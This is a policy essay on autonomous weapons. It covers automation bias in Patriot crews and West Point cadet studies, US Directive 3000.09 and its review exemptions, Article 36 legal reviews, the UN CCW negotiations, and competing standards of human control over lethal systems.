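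An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military's investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no details. Too much trust in the software may therefore only partly explain the F/A-18 shootdown.

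The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order effectively put Patriot out of action. Luckily, no more missiles came. In Bradshaw's terms, the Army had given the system more freedom than its ability to identify aircraft justified, and the Air Force then gave it less than its ability to stop missiles justified.

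The Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less confident that more human supervision will work. He recalls a general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and says people are very bad at staying alert through it. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

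### Who follows bad advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a task similar to the Patriot crew's. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and had five practice rounds with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

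After most answers, participants received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to be more dangerous than none. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. In their model, the probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent further up the index, and fell to 16 percent for people with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

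These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who drops a wrong answer after good advice is using the adviser properly, but counts towards the 25 percent just like someone who drops a right answer after bad advice. The curve is consistent with beginners over-relying on AI, but doesn't establish that they do.

Kahn and colleagues later separated good advice from bad, and tested future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so the cadet study is not an independent repeat of that survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

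Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated the rate at about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets still did much better, but they followed bad advice about twice as often as the first figures suggest.

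The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Its conclusion that people are more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The study counts 516, nearly all of them. But advice that is right at random should agree with a person's first answer about half the time. The "rejections" therefore seem to include cadets who had already given the correct answer, received advice that agreed with it, and had nothing to change.

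Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this attention to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. It is a good habit, but in this experiment the description of the adviser gave no information about whether its advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, much as an officer has to when a manufacturer says its system has been tested.

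It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their training in AI and military decisions could explain it, but they also knew more about AI to begin with and took the survey three years after the public did. No lives depended on their answers, and they weren't at the end of a long shift. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so ten rounds of unreliable advice can't reproduce the complacency that might develop over months with a very accurate system.

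Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the error belongs to the organisation, and better judgement among officers would not fix it. Kahn and colleagues similarly think that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept, and that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

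### Can anyone trust an autonomous weapon?

Testing and calibration depend on a system being predictable enough for its past performance to be a guide. In *"Trust but Verify"*, Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) doubt that autonomous weapons are that predictable. They distinguish trust based on predictability, which can apply to any artefact, from the deeper trust between people who understand one another's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argue that a weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for the simpler kind of trust. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper kind, but the way armies buy weapons, train with them and deploy them gives soldiers no opportunity to develop it.

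Wood lists their article among works that treat trust too simply. That seems a little harsh, since the article centers on a distinction between two kinds of trust. Its argument is weaker where it infers unpredictability from autonomy. That inference may hold for a machine that forms its own plans in a city, but the American definition of an autonomous weapon also covers Phalanx, which fires according to a few written checks. Phalanx is predictable enough to trust as a tool in open water with a crew that knows those checks.

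Soldiers already rely on weapons whose individual results they can't predict. Nobody knows exactly where an artillery shell will land, but testers have measured how widely shells scatter. A defender of autonomous weapons could fairly cite this precedent as long as the test measurements still apply. If the enemy repaints his trucks, the scatter of shells doesn't change much, but the error rate of a learned target recogniser might.

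Soldiers might not need deep trust in a machine if they had good reason to trust the people responsible for it. Horowitz and Kahn draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to separate trust, which grows out of shared experience, from confidence, which can come from norms, benchmarks and testing by others. A sergeant could then rely on a weapon without understanding its "values" if she had confidence in those who tested it and limited where it may fire. This seems more promising than encouraging her to bond with the weapon, but it requires institutions that deserve her confidence. The Patriot crews had confidence in an institution whose criteria were too broad for the war they were in.

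### Trusted by whom, and used against whom?

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an academic article on American, British and Australian defence documents, argues that officials present trust as a technical problem for engineers to solve, and that this pushes aside the political questions of whom armed forces will use the machines against and why. The article builds on Maja Zehfuss's claim that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war instead of restraining it.

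The article argues that some of the documents assume "our" machines are trustworthy and ethical while the enemy's are not. The Royal Australian Navy states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if the trust were certain to follow. An advisory committee to the US Navy wrote that adversaries are "almost certainly willing to tolerate less trust" in new autonomous systems.

An official could reply that a strategy for developing robots is the wrong place to debate which wars to fight, because governments and parliaments decide that. Whatever they decide, a machine that mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles is a danger to everyone. Engineers need a word for getting people to rely on machines to the right degree, and they usually use "trust".

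That defends the engineering work well, but it is a weaker defence of the documents, because several of them go well beyond reliability and link trusted AI to democracy, human rights and national values. These claims make it hard to dismiss questions about targets and purposes as somebody else's business. Calibration doesn't answer those questions, because a commander could know exactly how accurate a targeting system is and still use it against people he has no right to attack.

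The article is less convincing about consequences. By its own account, it doesn't show how this language affects military practice or policy decisions. It doesn't identify a case in which officials stopped asking who the targets were because a system was labelled "trusted", which would be stronger evidence.

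## How the categories decide which systems are reviewed and controlled

Some labels determine which questions officials ask about a system, although it is hard to show that the word "trusted" has ever stopped them from asking any. Under US policy, three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. A drone that the Pentagon classes as unarmed, or a missile that it classes as semi-autonomous, does not go through that review.

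### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive sets out a procedure and doesn't forbid any kind of weapon. The 2023 version condenses the procedure into a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

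A weapon's class depends on who chooses the target after activation. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets on its own. It is also "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out, time the shot and home in on the selected ones.

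Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target. Their classification therefore depends partly on the target's surroundings. A missile fired at a warship in empty ocean fits the description much better than the same missile fired into a crowded strait.

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic or non-kinetic. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and any system that is not a weapon system. Landmines are therefore not reviewed for autonomy under the directive, although they explode without anyone approving the target. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already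 govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them. Even if so, a program like Stuxnet would be exempt from this review regardless of how much physical damage it caused.

Among the weapons that remain, four groups are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are designed to work as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
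- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages, along with the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

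It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used this process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and reports that a Pentagon official would not discuss individual systems. Perhaps the military had no weapons that needed review, or developers may have kept their designs within the exemptions. In the second case, the policy would have influenced weapon design without any formal review. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

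### Has a new version replaced it?

On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. There was no public sign of an update by December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The lack of any public sign is fairly weak evidence that the 2023 text is still in force, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

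Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over force, and he asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks (Gallego, 2026). Two days before the letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill with its own rules on autonomous weapons. The bill emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026). If Congress passed such rules, a defence secretary could not remove them by rewriting a directive.

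### A gun, a jamming drone and a targeting program

Phalanx on a crewed American warship is armed, so the directive applies to it, and it is an autonomous weapon because in automatic mode it can select and engage targets by itself. But it is exempt from the directive's senior review because the crew supervises it, its targets are missiles, and it defends a ship with people on board against sudden attack.

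The exemption depends on the human role and the use. The gun would need senior review if the crew could not stop it or if a base used it against infantry. Replacing its written checks with a trained classifier would not by itself remove the exemption, but testers would still have to examine the new software.

Suppose a drone searches for enemy radars and jams them without human approval. If officials treat the jammer as ordinary equipment, the drone is an unarmed platform and the directive doesn't apply. If they treat the jammer as a weapon, the drone is an autonomous weapon, but it is probably exempt from senior review because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Either way, the drone probably needs no senior review. If it carried a warhead instead of a jammer, it would be much like a Harpy and would need review, even with the same search software.

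A microwave weapon would be harder to place, because its exemption could depend on whether an official calls burnt-out circuits kinetic damage.

The third system is a program that ranks buildings as possible targets for an officer. By itself it isn't a weapon system, so the directive doesn't cover it. If the army buys it as part of a weapon system and an operator selects each target, the combination is semi-autonomous and exempt from review. If the program sends its choices straight to a missile launcher, the combination can select and engage targets without an operator, so it needs review unless another exemption applies.

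| | Gun on a crewed ship | Jamming drone | Targeting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the directive apply? | Yes | Only if the jammer counts as a weapon | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Can it select and engage alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Why does it avoid senior review? | Supervised defence against equipment | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, or no weapon at all | An operator selects the target |
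| Which distinction decides? | Human role and use | Effect | Human role |
| What would bring it under review? | No way to stop it, or human targets | A warhead | A direct link to a launcher |

The type of software does not determine any of these results. It matters later, because developers must show that a system works as intended, and a large enough change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require another senior review.

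The result for the targeting program is the hardest to defend. An officer who checks a name for a few seconds, as Lavender's users reportedly did, has still formally selected the target. The directive requires weapon systems to allow appropriate human judgement, but this doesn't cover a program the army buys and runs separately from any weapon.

### Legal review under Article 36

Another review, required by Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, applies to many more weapons. States that have joined the treaty must determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they study, develop, acquire or adopt would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Israel hasn't joined the protocol either, so Article 36 did not oblige it to review Gospel or Lavender.

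A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for lasers designed to blind people. The reviewer then considers whether the weapon, in its normal, expected use, can be directed at a military target, whether its effects can be limited, and whether it causes needless suffering. Passing the review doesn't make every attack with the weapon lawful. For example, killing a prisoner with a legal rifle is still unlawful.

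Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, and states don't have to publish their findings. A state that classifies nearly everything as "not a weapon" can therefore formally comply while reviewing very little.

Whether Article 36 covers a targeting program depends on whether the program counts as a "means or method" of warfare. The argument for covering it is that it can change how an army attacks more than a new bomb would. If officers start choosing targets by a suspicion score, that looks like a new method of warfare even if they use existing bombs. Lawyers can't review every map and weather forecast that affects an attack, but they could limit review to software that proposes a particular person or object to attack.

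Recent American practice favours speed. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone equipment allows about ten days for a weapon's legal review once reviewers have the information they need. It also treats delay as a risk to weigh against those of using the equipment, and lets officials grant interim approvals when testing suggests a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

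Ten days may be enough to review a gun that lawyers have already reviewed in a slightly different mount. For a target recogniser that uses machine learning, most of the work is producing the information lawyers need before the review period starts. They can't tell whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without test results from the places where the army will use it.

Software that changes after approval is a problem for every kind of review. Lawyers generally accept that a weapon needs a new legal review if a modification alters what it does, but someone has to decide which updates qualify. The Pentagon's release on the counter-drone memo, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes a similar rule for safety reviews. The services may not repeat a safety review for the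 same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".

Small updates can add up to a material change even if none of them is material alone. Suppose a drone wrongly identifies 2 in every 100 civilian trucks as military when lawyers approve it, and the army requires a new review if an update raises that error rate by more than one percentage point. Ten updates that each add half a point would raise the rate to 7 in 100 without triggering a review. If the army instead compared every version with the one the lawyers approved, the third update would trigger a review.

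That solution works for updates that people install. But a weapon that learned in use would have no fixed version to compare, so lawyers would have to approve limits on how far it could change, and engineers would have to show that it stayed within them.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. A Group of Governmental Experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text.

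The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. The description doesn't mention machine learning, so the Harpy would qualify as readily as a drone with a neural network.

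"Functionally integrated" also seems to allow the software and the munition to be in different places. A program on a server that picks targets and sends drones to attack them could then be part of an autonomous weapon, which would address much of the CSIS paper's complaint about definitions limited to munitions. The same program would fall outside the draft's definition if an officer selected each target. Unlike the American definition, the draft requires the weapon to identify its target, which may exclude pressure mines.

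More drafts followed in June, July and September. The ICRC (2026) considered the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. The chair was still circulating suggestions on the definition paragraph on 31 August, according to documents listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, so the final wording may differ from December's. According to an automatic United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

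Adopting the report by consensus didn't mean that states agreed about what it was for. Their positions look roughly like this:

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| More than 70 states | Ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text |
| Türkiye | The text creates no new legal standard and should not lead to a binding treaty |
| United States | Existing law plus "appropriate levels of human judgment"; has long preferred non-binding measures |
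| Russia | Has long opposed a new binding treaty |
| China | Has supported a ban, but on a very narrowly defined class of weapons |

The count of more than 70 comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, and includes 66 parties to the CCW. A year earlier, Brazil made a similar statement for 42 states, including Austria and Belgium, according to Reaching Critical Will, which follows disarmament meetings. Türkiye added, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

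Campaigners wanted the November review conference to give states one year to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, with no promise that it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

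Both reactions are reasonable. Moving from "elements" to an instrument is progress by the standards of these talks. But the states that oppose a treaty gave up little, since they can still refuse to make the instrument binding when the two years end.

### Control, judgement and command

Many of these states want any instrument to guarantee "meaningful human control". No official definition exists, but the usual account, which Horowitz and Scharre set out in 2015, has three elements:

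1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

An officer who sends a Harpy into an area makes a conscious decision. If she knows that the only radars there belong to air defence batteries, she may well know enough for the attack to be lawful. If a civilian airport has switched on a similar radar since the last reconnaissance flight, she doesn't know enough, even though the weapon, its code and her training have not changed. Control in this sense depends partly on what she knows, so nobody can build all of it into the machine.

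The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is more flexible because it doesn't require a person to approve each target. People can exercise their judgment earlier, for instance by deciding where and when a weapon may operate. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, interprets the phrase to mean that people must in practice be able to "understand, intervene in, and override" a system. This interpretation is stricter than the directive's own classes, which include autonomous weapons that nobody can override after launch.

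The American phrase is flexible, which is both its main advantage and the main objection to it. A gun that has three seconds to stop a missile needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that loiters over a town for six hours, and "appropriate" can cover both. But an official who wants less supervision can also call that appropriate. "Meaningful" has the same weakness to some degree, though a critic can at least check for its three elements.

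Other governments use a mix of terms. The British defence ministry's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while its wider doctrine mentions "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases let allies endorse similar documents without agreeing on who must approve what.

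A proposal from April 2026 replaces "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". If "command" has its usual military sense of lawful authority, the test would be whether a responsible officer set the weapon's purpose and limits, not whether anyone managed each attack. This test suits one person in charge of 20 drones, who could not be expected to follow each one closely. It also keeps an identifiable person responsible for the result. But an officer can have full authority over a weapon and know almost nothing about what it is about to hit. Unless "meaningful" still requires the officer to have enough information, the change from control to command would mainly determine whom to blame.

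In the same month, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine moved towards less direct human control. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. In Scharre's terms, people would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present, or if many decisions don't count as "critical".

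### What should trigger a rule?

The simplest rule would sort systems by effect, with a strict review for kinetic systems and a light one for others. Inspectors can see a warhead, and weapons cause most of the direct harm. But a targeting program would get only a light review, while a gun that can hit only incoming shells would get a strict one. The ICRC proposes a more precise version based on what a weapon attacks. It wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to limit the rest to "military objectives by nature".

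A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a school is one only while soldiers use it, for example as a command post. A sensor may recognise a tank but will rarely be able to tell who is using a school, so limiting autonomous strikes to military objectives by nature matches what machines can do fairly well. However, the limit would prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, such as an autonomous strike on a bridge that an enemy column is crossing. It would also protect people only in part, because a strike on a tank can kill its crew.

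Governments could instead tie rules to the type of AI, on the grounds that learned software can fail in ways nobody foresaw. The clearest official example is from China, which in 2018 listed five features of the weapons it found unacceptable. One was that the weapon could learn by itself and expand its capabilities beyond human expectations, and another was that nobody could stop it once it had started. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, hardly any army would want one, so a ban would barely affect the weapons armies use.

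A broader rule for all machine learning would cover a missile that recognises tanks more accurately than its predecessor but leave out the Patriot software that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile. It would also give manufacturers a reason to keep old software when a learned model makes fewer mistakes. Software type is more useful for determining what evidence reviewers need than for deciding which systems they review.

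The human role is a better trigger for review and control because it directly concerns who decided to attack, and both the American directive and the UN draft rely on it. But a system can satisfy the rule even if its operator contributes nothing to the decision. Automation bias may lead the operator to approve whatever the screen shows, and an army under pressure may not allow time to do anything else.

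Supervisors could test whether the officer who approves a program's targets catches its errors. If the program recommends 500 targets in a week, they could secretly add 20 that they know to be false and block any strike on them. If the officer approves 18 of the 20, he is catching one error in ten, and his approval shouldn't be enough to class the system as under human control. Few armies would want to publish the results, but they could at least require such tests internally.

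The remaining option is to regulate each use. A rule could allow a naval gun's automatic mode in open water but not in a busy harbour. Reviewers would approve a weapon for stated targets, places and times, and a new use would need a new approval. The objection is that uses nobody listed arise in war, often within hours. Enforcing such a rule also requires records of what units did, whereas an inspector can check a weapon's design before it leaves the factory. Engineers can build in some limits, such as an area outside which a drone won't attack, but a built-in ban on attacking near civilians works only if the drone recognises them.

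On balance, it seems best to base review on function, so that a system is reviewed if its output can determine what gets attacked without an independent human decision. This would include a targeting program whose operator approves everything, and exclude the jamming drone unless its jamming is likely to injure someone. Reviewers should then approve systems for particular uses. A supporter of the current American rules could object that reviewers would have to study how an operator behaves, which takes longer than reading a design. That is a real drawback, but the quicker rule mostly measures whether someone has put an approve button on the screen.

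### Relabelling

Any criterion that triggers review or controls gives people a reason to describe a system so that it doesn't meet the criterion. A contractor who wants to avoid senior review can call a targeting program "decision support", an attack "local defence" or an armed drone "semi-autonomous". These descriptions may be honest, which makes the practice hard to police.

The directive's definitions can overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets on its own, but semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to engage only the targets they select. The Altius drone that Just Security examined arguably fits both definitions. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons partly resolves this overlap, because it covers only those with no mode designed for autonomous use.

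A manufacturer could remove a drone's target-selection mode before review and offer it later as an update. The drone that officials examined would then have been semi-autonomous. It makes more sense to approve a particular software version and require a new review before anyone installs or unlocks a mode that selects targets. Classifying every drone that might receive such an update as autonomous would not work, because that could include almost anything with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge.

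That rule works only if someone can inspect what is running on drones in the field, and usually only the army that wants the extra mode will have access. Its lawyers and testers would have to be able to delay the update even when a commander asks for it in the middle of a battle. The counter-drone memo, by contrast, discourages refusals and delays. An official who refuses a request has to send written reasons to a joint task force, and an official who hasn't answered within 30 days is reported to the defense secretary's office.
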